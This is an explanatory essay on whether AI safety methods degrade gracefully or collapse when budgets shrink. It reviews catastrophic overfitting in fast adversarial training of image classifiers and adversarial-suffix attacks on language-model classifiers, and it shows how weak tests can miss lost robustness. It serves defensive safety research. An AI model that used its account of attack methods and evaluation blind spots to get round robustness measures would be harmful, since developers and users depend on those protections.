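# Gradual decline or sudden collapse of AI safety methods under reduced budgets

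## What does it mean for a safety method to degrade gracefully or to have a cliff edge?

To make large AI models safer, companies train them to resist manipulation, collect people's judgments about which answers are good, search for failures before release, and examine the models' internal workings for hidden problems. Each method requires computing power, data, time or skilled staff, and a company may have less of these than it planned for. The resulting loss of protection can be gradual, which engineers call "graceful degradation", or sudden, which they call a "cliff edge".

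Suppose a team plans safety work on a model and then receives a tenth of the budget. It might keep most of the protection, if the early work does most of the good. It might keep about a tenth. Or it might keep none, because the work only starts to help at an amount the team can no longer reach. The outcome depends on the method, what exactly the team cuts and how it measures the result.

### Four methods and what they cost

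Adversarial training means training a model on inputs built to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Much of the cost is compute, because a program has to keep searching for new attacks during training. Researchers usually report the result under a stated attack, either as robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) still gets right, or as attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make a model misbehave according to a stated scoring rule.

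Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail. It produces coverage, which can mean either the share of the model's failure types that the search has found or the share of the total failure probability that those types account for. These shares can differ widely. For example, a team that finds the three most common of thirty failure types has covered a tenth of the types but perhaps nine-tenths of the probability.

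Preference data come from annotators who look at two answers from a model and pick the better one, a judgment called a preference comparison. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many comparisons so that it can score new answers, and then trains the main model to give answers that score highly.

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal workings to find hidden goals or behaviours. Auditors may use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many separately readable features. Training the autoencoder takes compute, and reading the features takes expert time.

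Red-teaming and audits find problems but don't fix them. Any protection they give depends on someone fixing what they find, so a developer can pay for a full search and still lose the benefit by cutting the repair work.

### Budget, protection and the curve between them

A method's budget is the compute, data, working time or staff that a developer spends on it. "A tenth of the budget" is meaningful only if the total is specified. The same issue arises in measuring the cost of backup hardware, which *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues, 1973) divides by the total cost of the machine. By that measure, a computer with three copies of everything spends two-thirds of its cost on fault tolerance, ignoring the small circuits that compare the copies. Dividing by the cost of the unprotected machine gives 200 per cent for the same computer.

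Protection is the measured reduction in harm or failure that a method gives, and a protection figure is of little use unless the reader knows how it was measured. If one kind of attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against an untreated model and 10 per cent of the time against the treated model, the method gives 80 percentage points of protection against that kind of attack. It could give only 15 points against a cleverer one.

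A budget-response curve plots protection against budget while the model, the attack, the scoring rule and the rest of the setup stay fixed. Elasticity measures the curve's steepness at any point as the percentage change in protection for a one per cent change in budget. A one per cent budget cut reduces protection by one per cent when elasticity is 1, and by almost nothing when it is near 0.

### Where the two terms come from

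Computer designers were using the idea of graceful degradation by the early 1960s. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described a computer for military command and control, where the whole system could never stop, even for maintenance. They ruled out a single computer because the failure of any part would disable everything, and a master computer with subordinates because losing the master would disable the rest. The D825 had up to four identical computer modules sharing up to sixteen memory modules, and any of the computers could run the operating program. When a module failed, the others carried on, perhaps at a reduced rate.

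Anderson and his co-authors described the idea but did not name it. Three years later, Burroughs (1965), which made their machine, listed "graceful degradation" among the advantages of adding processors in promotional charts for another modular military computer. Parhami (1988), in *From Defects to Failures*, later placed degradation fifth in a chain of six impairments: a defect in a component, a fault, an error, a malfunction, degraded service and failure. In his example, a weak joint in a car's brake piping breaks and fluid leaks, but the driver notices nothing until the pedal needs more force than usual. This degraded service is the driver's first warning, and it becomes a failure when the car has to stop and does not.

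Computer engineers recognized that systems that degrade gracefully can still collapse. Neumann and colleagues put the effects of a fault on a scale from complete tolerance to total collapse, with partial collapses in between, and remarked that crashes can be gradual or sudden. Borgerson and Freitas (1975), in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, counted resource exhaustion among four causes of crashes in such machines. A computer can lose modules one at a time with little harm and still crash when too few remain. The definition for safety methods is therefore limited to a range of budgets. A method degrades gracefully if a small cut in budget causes a small loss of protection at every point of the range considered, but it may still collapse outside that range.

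"Cliff edge" is a term from nuclear safety. The 2022 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines a cliff edge effect as severely abnormal conditions that result from "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small deviation in a parameter or a small variation in an input.

The term "cliff edge" came into frequent use after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011. Later that month the European Council asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the European Union. These "stress tests" covered over 140 reactors, according to *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) by ENSREG, the European group of nuclear safety regulators. In Belgium, the regulator FANC's *Belgian Stress tests specifications* (2011) told operators to assume that their protective measures failed one after another, however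 unlikely that was. For a total loss of power, operators had to report the capacity of the batteries, the hours until fuel damage became unavoidable, any cliff edge effects along the way and when they would occur, and what could prevent them. FANC gave two examples of cliff edge effects: batteries running out, and water rising over the top of a protective dike, where a further ten centimetres can flood a plant that was undamaged until then.

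France's regulator, ASN, applied the exercise to all its nuclear facilities, not only power reactors. The IAEA also revised its general requirements for safety assessment, which now include a margin to avoid cliff-edge effects, according to slides from an IAEA course at Tokai University (2024). ENSREG (2012) reported large differences between national approaches to natural hazards and difficulties in assessing cliff-edge effects beyond the conditions that the plants were designed for, and its reviewers recommended common European guidance. The engineers had drawings of the dikes and known battery capacities to work from, whereas AI developers generally have nothing comparable from which to calculate where a safety method will fail, so they have to find out by measuring.

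The nuclear usage also needs some adjustment to fit budgets. Rising water increases the threat to a fixed defence, whereas a budget cut reduces the defence against an unchanged threat. The battery is the closer analogy because it runs down. For a safety method, then, a cliff edge is a point at which a small further cut in budget causes a large loss of protection.

### Four shapes of curve

In an invented example using the model above, the full budget of 100 units lowers the attack success rate from 90 to 10 per cent, which gives 80 points of protection. Four methods could all give 80 points at the full budget but different amounts at smaller budgets.

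| Budget | Proportional | Saturating | S-shaped | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 90 | 72 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 80 |
| 25 | 20 | 70 | 26 | 80 |
| 10 | 8 | 56 | 1 | 0 |

On the proportional curve, a tenth of the budget gives a tenth of the protection, and the elasticity is 1 throughout. On the saturating curve, a tenth of the budget still gives 56 of the 80 points. A red team might produce such a curve if it finds the common failures in the first few hours and spends the rest of its time searching for rare ones.

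The S-shaped curve is flat at the top, steep in the middle and flat at the bottom. Preference data could behave like this if a reward model learns little more than noise from a very small set of comparisons, improves quickly once the set is large enough to show a pattern, and then has little left to learn. The step is the extreme case, in which the method works fully down to 20 units and not at all below that. An audit that depends on training one sparse autoencoder comes close to a step if there is no useful way to train a fifth of one.

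A small cut that does little harm is poor evidence about the effect of a large one, as the row for 90 units shows. A team that tried a ten per cent cut would recognise the proportional curve, because protection would drop by 8 points, but it could not tell the other three curves apart, because they all lose less than half a point. At full budget the S-shaped curve is slightly flatter than the saturating one, with an elasticity of about 0.03 against 0.05. At a tenth of the budget, however, the S-shaped curve gives almost no protection, while the saturating curve still gives most of it.

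The step clearly has a cliff edge. Whether the S-shaped curve has one is a matter of judgment. It loses 26 points between 35 and 25 units, which one team might call a cliff and another a steep slope. The answer depends on how small a "small further cut" is, so anyone who claims a cliff should say which cut and which loss they mean. If the measurements are noisy, they will also need a statistical test.

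### How many cliffs can add up to a slope

Developers often report protection as one average over many kinds of harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Suppose there are ten such categories, and each gains its full 80 points of protection in a single step, the first at a budget of 5 units, the second at 15, and so on up to 95. At 90 units, nine categories have their protection and the average is 72. At 50 units, five have it and the average is 40. The average always stays within four points of the proportional curve, and with a hundred categories the difference would be too small to see on a graph.

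Each category loses its protection all at once, so the method degrades gracefully only on average. At half the budget, five categories are as well protected as before and five have no protection. If the category with its threshold at 95 is biological weapons, a ten per cent cut removes all protection in that category, while the average falls by 8 points.

The arithmetic behind this is general. Write $b_i$ for the budget at which category $i$ gains its protection. If each category counts equally and gains the same amount, the average protection at budget $B$ is

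$$P(B) = P_{\text{full}} \times (\text{share of categories with } b_i \le B).$$

The shape of the total curve therefore depends only on how the thresholds are spread across the budget. Evenly spaced thresholds give a proportional curve. If most thresholds are low, the total saturates early, and if they cluster around a middle value, it is S-shaped. The total is a step, like the curve for each category, only when all the thresholds coincide. A smooth total can also occur when every category loses a little protection with every cut, so only separate curves for each category can show whether the categories have thresholds.

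The smoothing also fails when the categories depend on something in common. Neumann and colleagues described a telephone exchange in Kuala Lumpur that collapsed twice in two years, each time a few minutes before the annual horse race, in a community known for its gambling. The design assumed that callers acted independently, but on race day they did not, and the operating staff who might have noticed the overload were at the track. Similarly, if one engineer maintains the attack software for all ten categories, losing that engineer moves all ten thresholds to the same place, and the average drops as suddenly as the individual categories. The designers of the D825 rejected a master computer for much the same reason.

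### Less work and weaker work

A team can cut its budget by doing less of the same work or by switching to a weaker substitute. In adversarial training, less work means fewer training steps against the same attack, and a weaker substitute is an attack that takes less compute to build. A red team can use fewer hours of its experts' time, or use a program to do the search instead. A developer can buy fewer preference comparisons, or the same number from hastier annotators or another AI model. Auditors can have fewer days, or the same number of days without access to the model's internals. Shortening a test period from months to days counts as less work only if the testers keep the tools and access they had.

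Doing less of the same work moves a team down one budget-response curve. Switching to a substitute method puts it on a different curve, which may have another shape and a lower ceiling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human experts with a budget of $B$ units find $90B/(B+20)$ per cent of a model's failure types, and a program finds $60B/(B+2)$ per cent. With 100 units the experts find 75 per cent and the program 59. With 10 units the experts find 30 per cent and the program 50. The curves cross at 34 units, so the program finds more only when the budget is smaller than that. It cannot find more than 60 per cent at any budget, and if the types it misses include the dangerous ones, a poorly funded team may gain less from using it than the higher score suggests.

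Substituting a cheaper method can also make the loss in protection harder to measure. A team that does less of the same work will normally see the loss in its own tests, as long as it doesn't change them. But a team that trains its model against a weak attack, and then tests it with the same attack because that is all it can now afford, may get an excellent score and learn nothing about stronger attacks. After such a cut, the team has to measure protection with a test at least as strong as the one it used before, so some of the money saved on the method has to stay in the testing budget.

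## What happens when adversarial training is made cheaper?

Researchers have measured the effect of cheaper adversarial training most carefully on image classifiers. A small classifier trains in minutes or hours, so researchers can repeat the training hundreds of times with different budgets. The attack can also be defined exactly, which is harder for language models. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck.

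The attacker in these experiments may change every colour value in an image slightly. The standard limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written as an attack size of 8/255. Most people would not notice the change, but an ordinary classifier gets almost every attacked image wrong. Its robust accuracy is close to zero, so a classifier's robust accuracy after adversarial training is roughly the protection that the training gave.

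### Why a strong attack costs so much

Adversarial training tries to solve one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its correct label and $f_\theta$ the classifier with weights $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$ at any pixel, that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss small under that attack.

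Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The program starts from a small random change and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Then it computes the gradient again from the new position and repeats:

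$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big)$$

All of this happens every time an image comes up in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, give the rule of thumb that an attack of $N$ steps makes training about $N$ times slower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation more exactly for a ten-step attack. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as running the classifier forwards three times. The ten attack steps take the equivalent of twenty forward runs, and comparing the results with the clean image and updating the weights takes seven more, so a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as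 an ordinary one.

The cheap substitute is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full amount in a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. FGSM changes each image in one straight step, which works well only if the loss keeps rising in that direction up to the limit on the size of the change.

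Some of the computation in adversarial training adds no protection. On Wong and colleagues' hardware, an older recipe with seven-step PGD took 4,966 minutes. They cut seven-step training to 69 minutes by using a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, and saw no loss of robustness, although the two classifiers differed in design. A team whose budget shrinks should look for such savings before weakening the attack used in training.

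### The collapse

Wong and colleagues largely succeeded in showing that FGSM could replace PGD in training. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an attack size of 8/255 and tested them with a PGD attack of fifty steps and ten random starts, which was much stronger than any attack used in training.

| Attack used in training | Minutes | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
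| PGD, seven steps | 68.8 | 82.5% | 50.7% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 12.2 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 12.1 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 12.4 | 85.2% | 0.0% |

FGSM with a random start and a step size of 10/255 kept nine-tenths of the robust accuracy in less than a fifth of the time. The other two versions of FGSM took the same twelve minutes and gave no protection. When Wong and colleagues tried step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy rose up to 10/255, but it ended at 0 per cent for every step size above 11/255. A larger step takes no extra compute, so a budget-response curve measured in minutes would show both the 46 per cent robust accuracy at 10/255 and the 0 per cent at larger steps at the same budget. A team can cause this collapse by switching to the faster attack and setting the step size slightly too high.

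Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. For a while the classifier becomes more robust to both FGSM, the attack it trains on, and PGD. Then, within a couple of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), its accuracy against PGD drops to zero while its accuracy against FGSM rises. *SORA* (2026), a paper on making one-step attacks more accurate, describes the same pattern and reports that it is more common in one-step training, which implies that it can also happen in training with several steps.

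Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in finer detail by saving the classifier's weights every few dozen batches. In three runs of plain FGSM training, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 out of 100. Accuracy against ten-step PGD, measured once per epoch, fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent between consecutive readings. The fall took about 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints on either side of it, accuracy against PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 80 per cent.

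A team that had also cut its evaluation, and tested only with clean images and the FGSM attack, would see both scores improve. A slightly better test would also have missed the collapse, because a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 put the classifier's robust accuracy at 86 per cent, while ten-step PGD broke it. Anyone who knew the field would distrust a score of 86 per cent. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods under identical conditions, and none got above 57 per cent on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. But a team new to adversarial training might not know what a normal score looks like.

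The benchmark also contains a case in which a ten-step attack overestimated robustness. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to change linearly around each image, averaged 50.7 per cent accuracy against ten-step PGD and 47.2 per cent against fifty-step PGD. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of four different attacks, it averaged 32.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. Two normal runs near 47 per cent and one collapsed run near 3 per cent would give about that mean and standard deviation.

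### Why it happens

Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training attacks. Without a random start, FGSM moves a pixel by the full 8 or leaves it alone. A random start with a step of 16/255 has nearly the same effect, because a pixel that starts anywhere between −8 and +8 and moves by 16 always ends at the limit. With a step of 10/255, some pixels end in between. For example, one that starts at −5 ends at +5. A classifier trained only on full-size changes can learn to resist those and stay vulnerable to smaller ones. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD against a collapsed classifier, the changes it found lay between zero and the limit more often than for a healthy one.

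Variety is not enough to prevent collapse, however. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a different one-step attack and tests it against a control that uses the ordinary FGSM step. The control collapsed in one of three runs, even though it had a random start and a penalty for giving different answers before and after the attack. The paper links the collapse to the gradient becoming concentrated in a few pixels, since measures of that concentration change sharply just when robustness disappears.

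Other recent explanations concern what the classifier has learned by the time it fails. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed classifier has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, such as the wheels that help identify both cars and trucks. The paper gives the same explanation for robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy that can occur during adversarial training, so the loss of shared features cannot by itself explain why the collapse is sudden. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in a particular way. On this account, the classifier overfits to the pattern that the one-step attack leaves in an image, which would explain why it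 does so well against FGSM and so badly against other attacks.

Pan asks why training does not repair the damage. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's runs the classifier with averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44 to 46 per cent throughout the collapse. As Pan moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its starting level, while robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77 per cent. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so almost nothing pushes them back. By this time the cosine between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks, which is 1 when they are identical, had fallen from 0.82 to 0, and the classifier was in effect training on ordinary images.

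This is the most detailed account so far, and it fits the others fairly well, because they describe what the classifier learns and Pan describes why it gets stuck there. But it comes from a single-author preprint, and the close measurements are for one network on one dataset. The argument also has a gap, because Pan assumes in the mathematics that the weights drift at random but concedes that plain FGSM training, where the collapse was measured, pushes them steadily in one direction.

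Pan's measurements also show that the images fail at different times. Of the images the classifier had been getting right under attack, 16 per cent failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and those it had classified with the least confidence tended to fail first. Each image has its own threshold, as each category of harm did in the earlier ten-category example, but here the thresholds are so close together that the average drops almost vertically.

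### Remedies and their limits

The remedy that takes the least computation is to watch for the collapse and stop training when it happens. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of 128 training images, and stopped training if accuracy on that batch suddenly dropped. Early stopping raised the robust accuracy of both failed recipes in their table, to 38.9 per cent for the one without a random start and 40.4 per cent for the one with a step size of 16/255. Both were still six or seven points below the 46 per cent achieved with a well-chosen step size, and accuracy on clean images fell to 71 per cent because the runs ended with a quarter to a third of the training left.

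The check has to be strong enough to detect the collapse, and the three-step attack in Pan's experiment was too weak. Even a stronger check can fail. In one of Pan's runs, the model kept a high score against ten-step PGD on the 1,000 images set aside for checking, although it had lost its robustness on the test images. Pan knows of no measurement on the set-aside images that would have detected the loss.

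Most other remedies try to prevent the collapse. Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the fairest comparison of them because every method uses the same network, schedule and data. The table shows average accuracy against AutoAttack over three runs on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, Tiny-ImageNet |
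|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 | 476 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 | 135 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 | 135 |
| N-FGSM (more noise) | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 | 136 |
| GradAlign (gradient penalty) | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 | 599 |
| NuAT (consistency penalty) | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 | 255 |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 | 191 |

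The 37.3 per cent for plain FGSM looks like a moderate loss because Pan and Yao test with ten-step PGD after every epoch and report the best version from the whole run, so a collapse at epoch 20 does not show. A team that ran plain FGSM to the end and kept the last version could be left with almost no robustness.

The simplest way to prevent collapse is to add noise. A random start adds no training time but is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM draws its noise from a wider range and scores almost five points higher in the same time. *SORA* also describes methods that adjust the attack's step size during training, for instance by giving each image its own step size.

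Every figure in the table is for an attack size of 8/255, and a remedy that works there may not work against larger attacks, because the one-step attack relies on a linear approximation that gets less accurate with distance. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that a random start no longer prevents the collapse when the attack is larger. They proposed GradAlign, a regulariser (an extra penalty during training) that discourages the gradient from changing direction between an image and nearby points. This directly addresses the weakness of the one-step attack, but the penalty takes a lot of computation. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took a quarter longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace, and its robust accuracy was two points lower.

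NuAT, another regulariser, matched multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but reached only about half of PGD's accuracy on the two harder datasets. Pan traced a similar failure in a related method to the weight on one penalty. A weight of 4.0 worked on CIFAR-10 but gave 11.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, and lowering it to 1.0 restored accuracy to 26.6 per cent. A remedy may therefore need retuning for each new dataset, and the training times in the table do not include the time spent on that tuning.

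LIET did best overall, nearly matching the accuracy of multi-step PGD on all three datasets in about 40 per cent of the time. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, on these datasets and at this attack size, a developer who picks the right method can now cut compute by more than half and lose hardly any protection.

Pan's remedy resets the classifier to its running average whenever accuracy against ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Without the reset, the underlying method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. With it, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.5 per cent, level with multi-step PGD. But only one of those four runs needed the reset, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. When the trigger was set at 10 points in the run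 that needed it, the reset came one epoch later, after the running average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.9 per cent instead of 50.6. The reset does not save plain FGSM training, because its running average deteriorates along with the weights.

### Where the decline is smooth

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 looked at the total amount of compute and found a gentle slope. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps from one to ten, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs by compute into 19 groups, took the most robust classifier in each, and fitted a power law:

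$$\text{accuracy} = C \times (\text{FLOPs})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and $C$ is a constant. Because the exponent is 0.01, a one per cent cut in compute lowers robust accuracy by about 0.01 per cent of its value. A tenfold cut multiplies accuracy by $10^{-0.01}$, or 0.977, which would lower a classifier's accuracy from 60 per cent to 58.6 per cent. A hundredfold cut would lower it to 57.3 per cent.

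These losses are small even compared with the field's ordinary uncertainties. When Debenedetti and colleagues followed the published recipe for a well-known classifier, they got 59.9 per cent, while its developers had reported 63.6. That unexplained gap is larger than the predicted effect of a hundredfold cut in compute.

The curve also reflects only the best run in each group, so a run that collapsed would not affect it if another run with similar compute did well. The curve shows what a developer can achieve with the best choice of recipe at each budget. A developer who cuts the budget and chooses a poor recipe will get results below the curve, perhaps far below.

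Bartoldson and colleagues separated the size of the classifier from the amount of training data. With $N$ for the number of weights and $D$ for the number of training images, and assuming perfect synthetic images, their fitted formula for the loss under attack is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

The first term is the penalty for a small network, and the second is the penalty for too little data. The 0.48 would remain however much compute a developer spent, and it would be higher if the synthetic images were worse. Training takes about $7{,}822 \times N \times D$ FLOPs, so the formula also implies that the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute is to scale the network and the data at roughly the same rate.

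By this standard, the best earlier classifier was too large for the data it had. Bartoldson and colleagues matched its robustness with 20 per cent less training compute. When they used the same compute as the earlier classifier, a network less than a third of its size scored one percentage point higher against AutoAttack. Their record of 73.7 per cent came from a larger compute budget.

The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues implies a somewhat steeper curve than Debenedetti and colleagues found. If loss is converted to accuracy at the rate Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, a classifier at 73 per cent accuracy would fall to about 68 per cent with a tenth of the compute and 61 per cent with a hundredth, provided that the developer rebalanced the network and the data each time. The elasticity of accuracy with respect to compute is about 0.03. The difference may come partly from the data,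 since Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million synthetic images, while Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula to runs with up to 100 million.

A flat curve means that cutting compute loses little robustness, but also that improving robustness takes far more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10, about 90 per cent accuracy on attacked images, would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Their best classifier took a little over $10^{21}$. Three members of the research team misjudged many of the attacked images that had fooled this classifier too, because the attack had sometimes changed what the picture showed. The formula levels off near 90 per cent as well.

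Later work gives reason for caution about the absolute numbers. Pan and Yao banned synthetic images from their benchmark, citing a 2025 finding that very large synthetic collections can resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. If that happened here, the 2024 formula overstates both the benefit of adding data and the loss from cutting it.

### Less training or a weaker attack

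Neither scaling study is evidence that adversarial training can be made cheaper without a sudden loss of protection. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same ten-step attack in every run, so their formula has no term for the strength of the attack. The formula is also made of smooth power terms, so it could not show a sudden drop even if the data contained one. The two studies do support the narrower claim that, with a sound recipe, a developer who cuts compute, data or network size loses protection gradually and slowly.

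Wong and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison between training for fewer epochs and training with a weaker attack. With seven-step PGD, 40 epochs took 69 minutes and gave 50.7 per cent robust accuracy, while 10 epochs took 17.5 minutes and gave 45 per cent. Cutting the training time by three-quarters therefore lowered robust accuracy by about six points. Weakening the attack from PGD to FGSM lowered it by about five points with a good step size and by all fifty with a bad one. So in these classifiers, shorter training reduced robustness gradually, while a weaker attack caused either a small loss or a collapse, depending on settings that take no extra compute to change.

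When it works, FGSM is still faster than the shortened PGD training, reaching 45 per cent accuracy in 6.3 minutes rather than 17.5. A team that can run a strong attack on its classifier after every epoch has good reason to use FGSM, because it will usually notice a collapse and can go back to an earlier version. For a team that cannot run this test, shortening the PGD training is safer.

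## Does cheaper safety training fail the same way in language models?

Attacks on a chatbot are harder to study than attacks on an image classifier, because the attacker can type anything and someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided most of this difficulty by testing language models as classifiers. The models label an email as spam or not spam, for example, so a program can check every answer. This let the team run the same experiment on models whose sizes differ more than a thousandfold.

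### Adversarial training on text

Most of the models came from the Pythia family, whose developers pretrained every size on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The smallest classifier had 7.6 million weights and the largest 11.6 billion. Howe and colleagues also used Qwen2.5, a stronger family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and choosing the less harmful of two replies from an assistant. On a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests, and another language model judged the replies.

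All the attacks add a short piece of text to the input. The weakest tries random text until the model makes a mistake or the attempts run out. The strongest uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes a wrong answer more likely, and a third searches without gradients. The attack success rate counts only inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a model that was bad at the task would look easy to attack.

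Larger models were not reliably harder to attack, so a developer cannot count on size to make up for missing safety training. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, a program attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 examples drawn partly from the pool and partly from clean data. The attack started at 8 search steps and rose to 64 by the last round. The main tests used 128 steps, so a good score meant the model could resist a longer search than it had trained on.

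### A smooth decline within one method

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds lowered it to below 5 per cent for models of every size. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001 per cent of the pretraining compute lowered the success rate of one fixed attack from 50 per cent to under 10. A team that stopped after a few rounds would therefore keep much of the benefit. Howe and colleagues report no model size at which robustness suddenly disappeared.

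This is weaker evidence against a sudden collapse than it may seem, because Howe and colleagues did not try a shortcut like the one-step attack that can cause catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers. Even the earliest rounds with the gradient attack used eight search steps, and training kept reusing pooled attacks from earlier rounds. The experiments support the claim that running a sound method for fewer rounds reduces protection gradually, as it does in image classifiers. They don't show what a very short gradient search would do.

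The attacker's curve was smooth as well. Howe and colleagues fitted it with a formula in which $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and attack:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds of success. If $a$ were 0.5, an attacker with four times the compute would double the odds, raising a 2 per cent success rate to 3.9 per cent. The formula has no threshold below which attacks fail or above which they always work. But it gives an average over inputs, and each input has its own threshold, as with the ten harm categories in the earlier example.

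Howe and colleagues calculated the compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2 per cent of inputs and plotted it against the compute used for defence, with both axes logarithmic. The slope of the line is therefore the elasticity of the attacker's compute with respect to defence compute. It was below 1 at every model size they compared.

If the elasticity is 0.7, doubling the defence compute raises the compute an attacker needs by only 62 per cent, and doubling what the attacker needs takes 2.7 times as much defence compute. Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers gain when both sides double their compute, so defenders fall behind even without a budget cut. The same elasticity softens the effect of a cut, because with a tenth of the defence compute, an attacker would still need a fifth as much compute as before. On this measure, the protection from adversarial training declines gradually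 over the range they studied.

Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues extrapolate that, if this trend continued, attacking a big enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Their defence used a lot of compute to search for attacks, and they note that finding training attacks faster could make the defence scale better.

### How the cost grows with the model

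A larger model needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and the total rose. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a single-author preprint, builds a general measure on this kind of observation. The alignment burden is the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. Canale's hypothesis is that it follows a power law for each kind of risk,

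$$B = a N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the exponent to measure.

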